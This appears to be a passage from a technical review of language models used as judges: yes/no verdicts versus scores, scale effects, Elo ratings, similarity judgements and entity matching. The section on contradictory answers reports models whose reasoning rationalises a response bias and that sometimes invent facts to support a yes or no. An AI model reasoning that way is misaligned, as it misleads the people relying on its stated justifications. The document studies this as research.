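Reasoning also makes judges that give scores less uncertain. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked four judges to identify the better of two replies, in most cases by scoring each from 1 to 9. This task is a comparison, not a yes-or-no judgement, but a threshold could turn the same scores into yes-or-no judgements.

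A judge model assigns a probability to every possible score, but most users see only the score it writes. Suppose reply A has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, while reply B has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie on that measure, but A ranks higher by mean score, with 7.4 to B's 6.2. Across models, datasets and ways of asking, the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

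Reasoning removes much of the spread that makes the mean useful. When GPT-4o scored replies one at a time, the average standard deviation of its scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.10 for direct answers and 0.04 after reasoning. With the mean as the readout, direct scoring beat reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies, when the judge scored each reply separately:

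| | Likeliest score, direct → reasoning | Mean score, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% → 85.1% | 88.0% → 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% → 69.6% | 79.3% → 72.7% |

Reasoning appears to make GPT-4o slightly more accurate if the evaluator uses the most likely score, and slightly less accurate if it uses the mean. Reasoning made Llama less accurate with either method, but the loss was much larger with the mean. With direct scoring, which skips the reasoning, Llama's most likely scores for the two replies tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean chose the right reply in 69% of those ties.

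Small models did need to reason when they were shown two replies together and had to pick the better one without scoring them. The clearest case is Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained for grading. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, its accuracy was 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without. Guessing would give about 50%, so without reasoning it systematically chose the worse reply. Yet the same model reached 81.6% without reasoning when it scored each reply separately, so it could tell good replies from bad ones but failed to when asked to rank them directly. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also ranked replies better with reasoning, though by smaller margins. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two texts at once is harder for small models, so the gain from reasoning outweighs the lost spread.

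These results come from GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2024.

### Reasons for contradictory answers

Reasoning is not always an impartial check on a model's answers, because a model can reason and still contradict itself on simple comparisons. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. For the first question, it reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. For the second, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

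The researchers built 4,834 such pairs of questions about places, books, films, songs and historical figures. In each pair, the two questions differed only in the order of the things compared, so one answer had to be yes and the other no. They told 15 models from six developers to think step by step before answering and collected ten replies to each question.

A pair counted as contradictory only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all the questions of that type, such as those asking which of two books is longer. Finally, the question that it answered less accurately had to be the one whose right answer went against that leaning. These conditions exclude most random slips and pick out cases where a response bias seems to have decided the verdict. The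 rates for some of the models were:

| Model | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

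The models trained to reason contradicted themselves least, but more reasoning was not always better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two contradictory pairs with the small reasoning budget and about twelve with the large one. With the small budget, it failed to give a clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions, often responding instead that it lacked the information. With the large budget, this fell to 6.5%, but the model sometimes invented facts to support a yes or a no.

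Explicitly allowing "N/A" as an answer lowered the rate from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku but only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o-mini, and it slightly raised the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode off.

The lowest rates are hard to interpret because one of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 2% of the pairs that had passed their filters were still ambiguous. Ambiguity might therefore account for some or all of the contradictions in the best models, but it can't account for a rate of 13%. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Arcuschin and colleagues had every model reason before answering, so their results show that a response bias can survive reasoning, but not whether reasoning weakens or strengthens it.

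A contradiction could also arise without any bias, if changing the order of the names changes which facts the model recalls. In about half of the contradictory pairs for a typical model, the only inconsistency was in the facts, such as two different release dates for one film. In another 18%, the model used the same facts for both questions and changed only its argument, which a difference in recall can't explain.

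Arcuschin and colleagues looked for a bias that exists before the reasoning starts by examining the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it read the prompt. A simple statistical model trained on this activity predicted how often Llama would say yes to each type of question, and explained about two thirds of the variation on types it had not seen in training. The bias was therefore partly present before Llama started reasoning. This doesn't prove that the bias caused the answers. They suggest testing that by altering this activity and checking whether the answers change.

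## Is a numerical score better than a yes or no?

If a judge answers "yes" to 300 comments, a moderator who has time to read only 50 a day can't tell which to read first. If the judge gives each comment a toxicity score instead, the moderator can start with the highest. The moderator can also choose the threshold after seeing how many comments would exceed it, and change it later without running the judge again. A score near the middle of the scale can also suggest that a comment is borderline, which a plain "yes" can't.

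Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured what is lost when yes/no verdicts are used to pick the best item. They had three judge models grade 15,406 chatbot replies in five formats to select good replies for training other models. With yes/no verdicts, several replies tied for the top grade in 77% to 78% of prompts, so most selections were random picks among the tied replies.

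Ties also matter when a judge's grades directly reward a model during training. In a common method, the model writes several replies to a question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge says "true" to all of them, the model learns nothing from that question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as rewards. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, but models trained with them did better in only 10 of 16 comparisons. If the two formats were equally effective, ratings would do at least that well by chance about 23% of the time. Ratings won seven of eight comparisons when the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but only three of the other eight. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models on the replies they had selected and could not detect a difference in results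 between the formats. Scores reduce ties, but these experiments give only weak evidence that this leads to better models.

One argument against scores is that models use the available numbers unevenly. Gondara and colleagues found that a 0 to 100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. That is two to three times as many as a 1 to 5 scale gave, although the 0 to 100 scale has about twenty times as many numbers.

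A score of 70 may also mean different things for different items. If a model gives 70 to both a quiet threat and a joke full of swear words, the first score may reflect how serious the threat is and the second how likely the joke is to offend anyone. A single threshold gives both items the same label. Someone also has to choose that threshold, whereas with a yes/no prompt the model applies its own. A poor threshold may explain why ChatGPT and PaLM2 became less accurate on toxicity when Atreja and colleagues asked for a score instead of a label.

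### Three ways to get a score

The simplest score is a number that the model writes. Any model can produce one, with or without reasoning first, but models repeat the same few numbers, which leaves many items tied. These ties are why stated confidence did so badly when false alarms had to be rare.

The token probability p(yes) can also serve as a score, and it produces far fewer ties, at least when the model answers directly.

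A tournament needs no numbers from the model. The judge sees two comments at a time and picks the more toxic one, and a program turns the wins and losses into ratings. One way to do this is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess players. Every comment starts with the same rating, such as 1500. Before comment A meets comment B, the program calculates A's expected result from their ratings, R_A and R_B:

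> E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K controls how fast ratings move. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A has 1600 points, B has 1400 and K is 32, E is 0.76, and there are two possible updates:

If A wins, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.76) ≈ 8 points and B loses 8. If B wins, A loses 32 × 0.76 ≈ 24 points and B gains 24.

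The unexpected result moves the ratings three times as far as the expected one would. After enough matches, the ratings rank the comments by toxicity, and the judge never has to make a score such as 70 mean the same thing for every comment.

The ratings are only relative, though. Even in a batch of perfectly polite comments, one would get the highest toxicity rating. To get yes/no verdicts, the user has to find the rating at which comments start to count as toxic, for example by adding to the batch some comments that people have already labelled.

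Tournaments also require many more prompts. Scoring 100 comments takes 100 prompts, but comparing every pair takes 4,950, so in practice each comment is compared with only some of the others. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches, because each result adjusts ratings that earlier results have changed. Finally, judges often favour the comment shown in a particular position. Gondara and colleagues found this bias in both comparative formats they tested, though its direction differed between judges. Running each match twice with the comments swapped balances this out but doubles the number of prompts.

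### Scores against verdicts

Few studies put the same items to the same model in both formats, but *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* does. In it, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, used GPT-4o to test how well their tool Muse assigns themes, or codes, to excerpts. The results contain ten pairs of settings that differ only in whether the model answered yes or no or gave a number from 1 to 10. Within each pair, the number of examples, the number of excerpts per prompt, and whether the model explained before answering were the same.

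They measured agreement with human coders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Scores had a higher kappa in seven of the ten pairs, but the average kappa was almost the same, 0.512 for scores and 0.500 for yes/no.

Even this small lead may not be real, because the researchers chose the threshold for each code to maximise kappa and describe no separate data for testing it. Suppose two thresholds would each give a kappa of 0.50 in the long run, but in this sample one gives 0.52 and the other 0.48. Picking the better one adds 0.02 by luck. The yes/no format has no threshold to choose, so it can't gain in this way. Luck matters most in small samples, and the search for the best settings used only about 30,000 words per dataset, or fewer than 400 excerpts of the tool's usual length, so a rare code may have had only a few positive excerpts.

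A later test in the same study measured the effect of the tuning. GPT-4o's scores had a kappa of 0.461 with one threshold for all codes and 0.536 with a separate threshold for each code. This gain of 0.075 is about six times the lead that scores had over yes/no answers. The later test included more codes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but without the tuning, scores could easily have done worse than yes/no answers.

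The researchers justify this by saying that a Muse user would also adjust the threshold for each code. That's a fair description of the tool, but a user who has read a few dozen excerpts can't set the threshold as well as researchers who had the right answer for every excerpt. Wienholt and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their X-ray thresholds on separate images.

Some of the gap is probably real, in which case an 8 doesn't mean the same for every code. The meaning of a score also depends on the model. The best single threshold was 8 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but 9 for o3 and GPT-5, so a user who upgrades the model may have to choose the threshold again.

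Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, fixed the threshold for a yes in advance. They had four open models (Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes) read the abstracts of medical articles and decide whether each article belonged in a review of a particular group of drugs. There were 15 reviews, and on average experts had accepted 19% of the abstracts. The models answered yes or no, or wrote a score from 0 to 5. The researchers also read the token probabilities for yes and no. They divided written scores by 5 and counted anything above 0.5 as a yes, so a score of 3 was enough.

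They used two measures that treat the threshold differently. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the final verdicts with the experts' decisions, and is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well the scores rank accepted abstracts above rejected ones across all thresholds. Random scores would get about 0.19 here. These are averages over the models, the reviews and two prompts:

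| | AUPRC (ranking) | MCC (verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Written score, 0 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Token probability | 0.36 | 0.17 |

In all 15 reviews, written scores ranked the abstracts better than yes/no answers but gave worse verdicts. The verdicts were probably worse because the models' scores were too high for a threshold between 2 and 3. With one prompt, the models gave a 3 or more to roughly 80% of the abstracts that the experts had rejected. A higher threshold might have reversed the result for verdicts. This study has the opposite problem to RAND's, because its scores had no tuning at all. The AUPRC comparison also favours scores by design, since abstracts with the same yes/no answer can't be ranked against each other.

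Token probabilities did best on both measures, by a wide margin on ranking, although they came from the same yes/no question. But the RAND researchers report that written scores did better than token probabilities. They used a much stronger model, GPT-4o, converted the probabilities to a 1 to 10 scale, and tuned the thresholds. If GPT-4o also explained its decision before answering, as it did in RAND's best settings, its probabilities may have lost much of their spread.

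A user with a few hundred labelled items can therefore expect to gain something from scores, provided they use some of the labels to choose the threshold and the rest to check it. Without labels, relying on a written score is risky, because an arbitrary threshold can easily do worse than the model's own yes or no.

### The scale is part of the question

If a written score simply reflected an inner measurement, a model that gives 3.5 out of 5 would give 70 out of 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. For toxic statements and sentence similarity, each model's scores on three scales agreed closely after conversion. For open-ended chatbot replies, agreement averaged 0.74 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and was only 0.48 for Mistral 7B.

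They then asked which scale brought models closest to people. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The table shows the agreement between the students' average rating and the models' average rating. The measure is the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently gives higher numbers than the other:

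| | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0 to 5 works best overall. But it beats 0 to 100 by only 0.013 on all items, and each benchmark contributes 25 items, so the lead could easily disappear in another sample. The weak result for 0 to 10 may also come more from the students than from the models. Agreement among the six male raters was 0.836 on that scale, compared with 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale, while the models agreed with each other slightly better on 0 to 10 than on the other two scales.

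The main experiment in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) measured only how far scores move when the scale changes, and did not involve people. It used newer models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) and 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, ran either from a negative number to a positive one or upwards from 0 or 1, and allowed either decimals or only whole numbers. The models rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 comments. Jo and colleagues converted every score to a 0-to-1 range and divided that range into three equal categories: low, middle and high.

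| Change to the scale | Average movement (0 to 1) | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Some of these changes would occur even if the judge were perfectly consistent. On a scale from 1 to 3, a score of 1.6 converts to 0.30, which is in the low category. A judge limited to whole numbers has to round 1.6 up to 2, which is in the middle category. The models also drew their answers partly at random, and the study reports no repeat runs on an unchanged scale, so some texts might have changed category even if the scale had stayed the same.

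Neither explanation accounts for the toxicity results, where adding or removing negative numbers changed the category of about 40% of comments. When decimals were allowed, 47% to 52% of comments fell in the high category on scales with negative numbers, but only 12% to 22% did on scales without them. In the prompt, the lowest number meant no toxicity, but the models seem to have used 0 for "not toxic" even when the scale went below 0. A mildly toxic comment might then get a 4 both on a scale from 0 to 20 and on one from −10 to 10. When scores are converted to run from 0 to 1, that 4 becomes 0.2 on the first scale, which is low, and 0.7 on the second, which is high. Using labelled comments to choose a threshold for each scale could probably undo much of this shift, but a threshold carried over from one scale to the other would fail badly.

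Jo and colleagues also compared a short prompt with one that added a detailed rubric. Under the toxicity rubric, the model rated insults, threats, profanity, attacks on identity, and hate and harassment before giving a final score. Adding a rubric made almost no difference to how much scores moved, which suggests that the models have trouble turning a judgement into a number rather than knowing what to look for. More reasoning helped only a little. In the three open models, raising reasoning effort from lowest to highest reduced the share of texts that changed category by 2.6 percentage points for negative numbers and 1.1 for decimals, and made no clear difference for the number of points on the scale.

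Toxicity was also the hardest construct to score by other measures. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges use a 1 to 7 scale, 97% of their judge designs differed from the human toxicity ratings by more than half a point on average, compared with 3% for sentiment. In Jo and colleagues' data, toxicity scores correlated only weakly with the human labels (0.24 to 0.38). But those labels record the share of people who found a comment toxic, while the models rated how toxic it was. Nearly everyone may agree that a mildly toxic comment is toxic.

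### Correcting a preference for certain numbers

In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) tried to measure a model's bias towards particular numbers directly. They told the model, in ten different wordings, to pick a random number from the scale, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each number. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B leaned towards the highest number, Gemma-2-9B towards both ends, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B usually towards 1.

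To correct a score, they adjust the logit of each number y:

> corrected logit(y) = logit(y) + λ × (log U(y) − log P(y))

Here P(y) is the number's probability in the random test, U(y) is its probability if all the numbers were equally likely, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Asato and colleagues chose λ on separate labelled data. When λ is 1, the correction amounts to dividing each number's probability by P(y) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a text a 5 with 60% probability and a 4 with 40%, but in the random test it picked 5 three times as often as 4. This correction changes the probabilities to 33% for 5 and 67% for 4, and lowers the average score from 4.6 to 4.33.

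The best version puts the description of the real task before the request for a random number. For ratings of how similar two sentences are, it raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of that gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. For ratings of how coherent summaries are, the average correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.38.

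The correction barely helped when models rated the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Four of the five models gave most replies a 3 out of 4, although 4 was the most common human rating. But they rarely picked 3 as a random number, so the correction treated 3 as underused and made it even more likely. Models can therefore bunch their scores for reasons other than a general tendency to pick certain numbers. For example, they may tend to avoid giving any reply the top score. Contextual calibration, the placeholder method, did slightly better on this task, with an average correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.14.

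### Fine or coarse?

Li and colleagues favour a scale of 0 to 5, while Gondara and colleagues found that 0 to 100 separates more items than 1 to 5. These findings don't conflict over how many levels a scale should have, because Li and colleagues allowed decimals on every scale. A judge could write 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. Their result concerns the numbers at the ends of the scale, and it gives no reason to limit a judge to six levels.

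Jo and colleagues' results differed by task. On film reviews, whole-number scales with three points had the lowest correlations with human ratings, between 0.87 and 0.90, while the best scales reached 0.95. On political leaning, three points did best, with an average macro-F1 of 0.58 on whole-number scales, compared with 0.48 for 21 points. But the two tasks used different measures. A rank correlation measures whether the model puts reviews in the right order, and three levels leave many ties. For political leaning, the model's score had to fall in the right third of the scale. A model that rates a sentence as leaning slightly left can give it −3 on a scale from −10 to 10, which falls in the middle third and counts as neutral. If it can only choose −1, 0 or 1, it may well choose −1. The fixed boundaries could therefore explain the poor result for 21 points, even if the model ranked the sentences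 just as well.

The choice of measure can even reverse the order of the formats. Gondara and colleagues compared judges by Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order. The yes/no format came first under tau-b, which adjusts for ties, and last under tau-a, which doesn't. Suppose people rank four replies from best to worst, and a judge says yes to the top two and no to the others. It orders four of the six pairs correctly and leaves two tied, so tau-a is 0.67 and tau-b is 0.82. A judge that ranks all four but swaps two neighbours gets 0.67 on both. Tau-b therefore gives the yes/no judge the higher score, although that judge can't tell which reply is best.

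Adding a third grade recovers some of the information that a yes or no loses. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, points out that if a set of answers falls from excellent to barely acceptable, every pass/fail verdict stays the same. Cole recommends at least three grades, such as "fully met", "partly met" and "not met", because some of those answers would then drop to the middle grade.

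*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents, makes the same recommendation on weaker evidence. It converted grades of 0, 0.5 and 1 into two classes, and the ranking of the judges changed almost completely. GPT-5.4, which had given a 0.5 in 28% of cases, gained 12 percentage points. But the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, so it favoured the judges that had given 0.5 most often. A fair test would have asked the same judges a yes/no question, because a judge that cannot choose 0.5 will sometimes choose wrongly.

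The best number of levels on a scoring scale depends on what the user will do with the scores. Picking the best reply or the 50 worst comments requires a fine scale or, better still, token probabilities, because a coarse scale produces ties that have to be broken at random. Extra levels help sort items into two classes only if the user has labelled data to set the threshold.

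## What changes when the model rates similarity instead of deciding sameness?

Like any written score, a similarity score needs a threshold, and it also depends on the scale. But even with a perfect measure of similarity, a forum's owner might not know which questions to merge, because asking how similar two questions are is different from asking whether they are the same.

To rate similarity, a judge weighs everything that two texts share against everything that differs. To decide whether they are the same, it has to check whether any difference matters for the purpose at hand, because a single one that does makes them not the same. "How do I reset my router?" and "How do I restart my router?" share five of their six words and concern the same device, so a similarity of 80 out of 100 is reasonable. But they are different questions if the forum uses "reset" and "restart" as the manual does.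 Questions can also count as duplicates without being very similar, as Bogdanova and colleagues' two Ubuntu questions do.

Suppose the forum's owner has a model rate ten pairs of questions. The five matching pairs score 95, 90, 85, 72 and 70. The five non-matching pairs score 80 (the router pair), 66, 60, 40 and 20.

| Threshold | Matching pairs accepted | Non-matching pairs accepted | Correct verdicts |
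|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| 68 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| 82 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 8 of 10 |

The AUROC is 0.92 in every row, because the matching pair scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible comparisons with a non-matching pair. Both exceptions involve the router pair, whose score of 80 is higher than the 72 and 70 of two matching pairs. Any threshold low enough to accept those two also accepts the router pair, so no threshold gets all ten pairs right. The model may have rated the similarity of the router questions sensibly, but the owner needed to know whether they were the same question.

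### One changed sentence in a document

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) measured how models score the similarity of texts that differ in one sentence. They took articles from the English Wikipedia and changed one sentence by inserting "not", by swapping "and" with "or", or by replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article. They placed between zero and nine sentences on each side of the changed one, and in half of the settings these came from an unrelated article. Seven models then rated how similar the altered passage was to the original on a scale from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4, and each scored at least 100 documents in every setting.

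Every model lowered its score most for the inserted "not", less for the replaced name and least for the swapped conjunction, but the size of these drops varied greatly between models. When the passage was a single sentence, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave it and its negation an average of 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 52. Both scores are defensible because the two sentences contradict each other but share a topic and nearly all their words, whereas "no" would be the only right answer if the question were whether they mean the same.

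Longer passages scored higher, presumably because the changed sentence was a smaller part of the whole. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 99% of the pairs 90 or higher, while GPT-4o rated only 16% that high. A program that treats scores of 90 or more as "the same" would therefore accept nearly all of these altered passages with GPT-5.6 Sol and reject most of them with GPT-4o. Accepting them might do little harm in an encyclopedia, but it would be dangerous in medical records if "is allergic to penicillin" had become "is not allergic to penicillin".

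The position of the change mattered much for only two models. With the original surrounding text, changes in the first half of the passage got scores up to 5.3 points lower than changes in the second half from GPT-4o, and up to 6.0 points lower from Gemma 4. For the other models, the gap was at most about one point. Unrelated surrounding text raised the average score in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and type of change, most of all for negation. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that a negated sentence can contradict the rest of its own article but not an article about something else.

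Scores also varied between runs on identical input. For single sentences, two runs differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the model. So for some models, chance alone can change a single score more than the position of the change usually does.

The main prompt defined similarity by underlying ideas rather than wording, and described four bands of the 0 to 100 scale, with 76 to 100 for identical or nearly identical meaning. The researchers then tried three other prompts on Gemma 4. One kept the definition but removed the bands. Another rescaled a widely used 0 to 5 rubric to 0 to 100, and reserved the top level for completely equivalent texts.

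The last prompt asked Gemma 4 to list the facts in each document as triples of subject, relation and object, instead of giving a score. A program then divided the number of triples the two lists shared by the number of distinct triples in the two lists combined.

| Prompt | Average score with a negated sentence | Score for two identical documents |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and four bands | 81 | almost always 100 |
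| Definition only | 91 | almost always 100 |
| Adapted 0 to 5 rubric | 64 | almost always 100 |
| Triples compared by a program | between 47 and 51 | 58 on average |

With a threshold of 70, the average negated document would pass under either of the first two prompts but fail under the adapted rubric. The bands affected the general level of the scores, and removing them also shrank Gemma 4's penalty for an early negation from 6.0 points to 0.9. But the order of the three kinds of change was the same under all three prompts that asked for a score.

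Gemma 4 placed 75% of the documents with a swapped "and" or "or" in the top level, even though that level was reserved for complete equivalence. The score was therefore still not a test of sameness. Such a swap may often be trivial in an encyclopedia, but it can change who owes what in a contract.

The triples failed the simplest check, which is to compare a document with itself, even though they look more objective. The sentence "The half-built sloop was formally christened Stork on 25 May 1756" scored 33 against an identical copy because Gemma 4 attached the date to "the half-built sloop" in one pass and to "Stork" in the other, and the program accepted only exact matches. An altered document outscored an identical one of the same length in 37% to 41% of comparisons, not far from the 50% expected if the changes had no effect. More lenient matching might help, but someone would then have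 to decide which differences to ignore, which is the original question of sameness.

### Is A as similar to B as B is to A?

If one question is the same as another, the reverse must also be true, but people's judgements of similarity can depend on the order of comparison. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati had two groups rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20, with each pair shown to the two groups in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. For example, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

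Tversky's explanation starts from the features that people think of. Shared features raise similarity, while features that belong to only one of the two things lower it:

> similarity of A to B = shared features − α × (features of A alone) − β × (features of B alone)

People attend more to the thing they are asked about than to the thing they compare it with, so α is larger than β. Suppose two countries share 10 features, the small one has 2 of its own and the large one has 8. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the similarity of the small country to the large one is 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. The similarity of the large country to the small one is 10 − 4 − 0.5 = 5.5.

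Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight models, including GPT-4, Mistral 7B and several versions of Llama. They tested 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature, using three wordings and four temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. For each combination, they tested whether the scores were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first. They also put both orders into one prompt. They expected no difference there, because a person who sees both orders would probably give the same rating twice.

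They report that nine combinations met both conditions, although their table lists only eight. At the 5% significance level they used, about five of 96 tests would be positive even if order had no effect, so this is weak evidence for a human-like asymmetry. Three of the eight listed results also came from the wording "how similar are A and B?", which makes neither country the subject of the comparison, so Tversky's account gives less reason to expect an effect there. GPT-4 met the conditions in one of its twelve combinations.

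A model whose average score is the same in both orders can still score individual pairs differently when the order is swapped. If it gives a pair 72 in one order and 66 in the other, a threshold of 68 produces two different verdicts, unless the user averages the scores.

### Duplicate questions and product records

A model can treat similar sentences as equivalent even when the prompt asks only for a yes or no. In *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT whether pairs of sentences "have the same semantics". It was right about 88% of the equivalent pairs but only 44% of the others. In two of the errors they show, both sentences describe a rise or a fall in some value but give different figures. Newer models do respond to such details, since all seven in Aksoy and colleagues' study lowered their scores for a changed name, place or date.

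On pairs of questions from Quora, the model answered correctly 78% of the time with the same prompt. Asking it to think step by step raised this to 80%, and giving it five labelled examples raised it to 90%. The test had only 50 pairs, so these are gains of one and six correct answers over the original 78%, and both could be partly due to chance.

Online shops face a similar problem when they compare prices and need to know whether two offers are for the same product. Researchers call this entity matching. For example, the offers "DYMO D1 – Roll (1.9cm x 7m)" and "DYMO D1 Tape 12mm x 7m" have the same brand, product line and length, but one label tape is 19 mm wide and the other 12 mm, so a customer who needs one can't use the other.

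*Using ChatGPT for Entity Matching* (Peeters and Bizer, 2023) tested different prompts on 433 pairs of offers, mostly chosen to be difficult, of which 50 were real matches. When the prompt asked whether two "entity descriptions" refer to the same real-world entity and left the form of the answer open, ChatGPT found all 50 matches but, according to the published precision, also accepted 51 wrong pairs. With a prompt that asked whether the descriptions "match" and required a yes or no answer, ChatGPT accepted 16 wrong pairs and missed one match.

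Peeters and Bizer improved the results further by adding rules that the brand, model name, model number and other features had to be the same if both offers gave them. ChatGPT then accepted 12 wrong pairs and still found 49 of the 50 matches. Adding the price, which doesn't identify a product, to offers that gave the brand and title lowered the share of matches found from 94% to 70%, probably because the prices were in different formats and currencies.

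They conclude that forcing a yes or no improved the results in every case, but one of their four comparisons shows no change. A larger study by Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023), *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, reversed another of the early findings, that the word "match" usually works better than the longer phrase. It covered six models, four sets of product offers and two sets of academic publications. The table shows the average F1 score for five of the models. (For the publications, the prompts said "publication" instead of "product".)

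| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "match", yes or no required | 50.4 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 60.5 | 41.7 |
| "refer to the same real-world product", yes or no required | 85.3 | 88.9 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 68.3 |
| "refer to the same real-world product", free answer | 85.4 | 89.5 | 80.3 | 72.1 | 62.1 |

The longer phrase did better for every model, and GPT-4o mini gained 35 points. With "match", GPT-4o mini's F1 on WDC Products, one of the product sets, was only 21. A program that accepted every pair would have scored 34, so GPT-4o mini must have missed many real matches. One likely reason is that "Do the two product descriptions match?" can also mean "Do the descriptions agree?", and two shops rarely describe a product in the same way. The longer phrase makes clear that the question is about the product.

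The results for free answers partly reflect how the software parsed them. Peeters and colleagues counted any reply without the word "yes" as a no, so "Both descriptions refer to the same printer" would count as a rejection. This may explain why GPT-4o's F1 on WDC Products fell from 87 to 24 when a prompt about "entities" no longer required a yes or no, although GPT-4's score hardly changed.

Newer results come from sanctions lists, which banks must check to avoid dealing with the people and companies on them. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) collects 755,540 pairs of records, most of them judged by analysts. One pair describes two men called Khalid Mehmood, both from Punjab and both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. An older matching program, which combines 18 measures such as the similarity of names and the overlap of identifiers, gave the pair a score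 of 0.98 out of 1, even though the men have different national identity numbers and fathers.

Smith and colleagues tell the language models to look for conflicts instead of similarities, and to answer "positive" unless they find one. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 99%, compared with 91% for the older program. Always answering "positive" would score 87%, because 77% of the pairs are matches. Smith and colleagues did not test the same models with a prompt about similarity, so we can't tell how much the search for conflicts contributed. It also led some models to treat a date that was off by one day as proof of two different people, when it was only a typing error.

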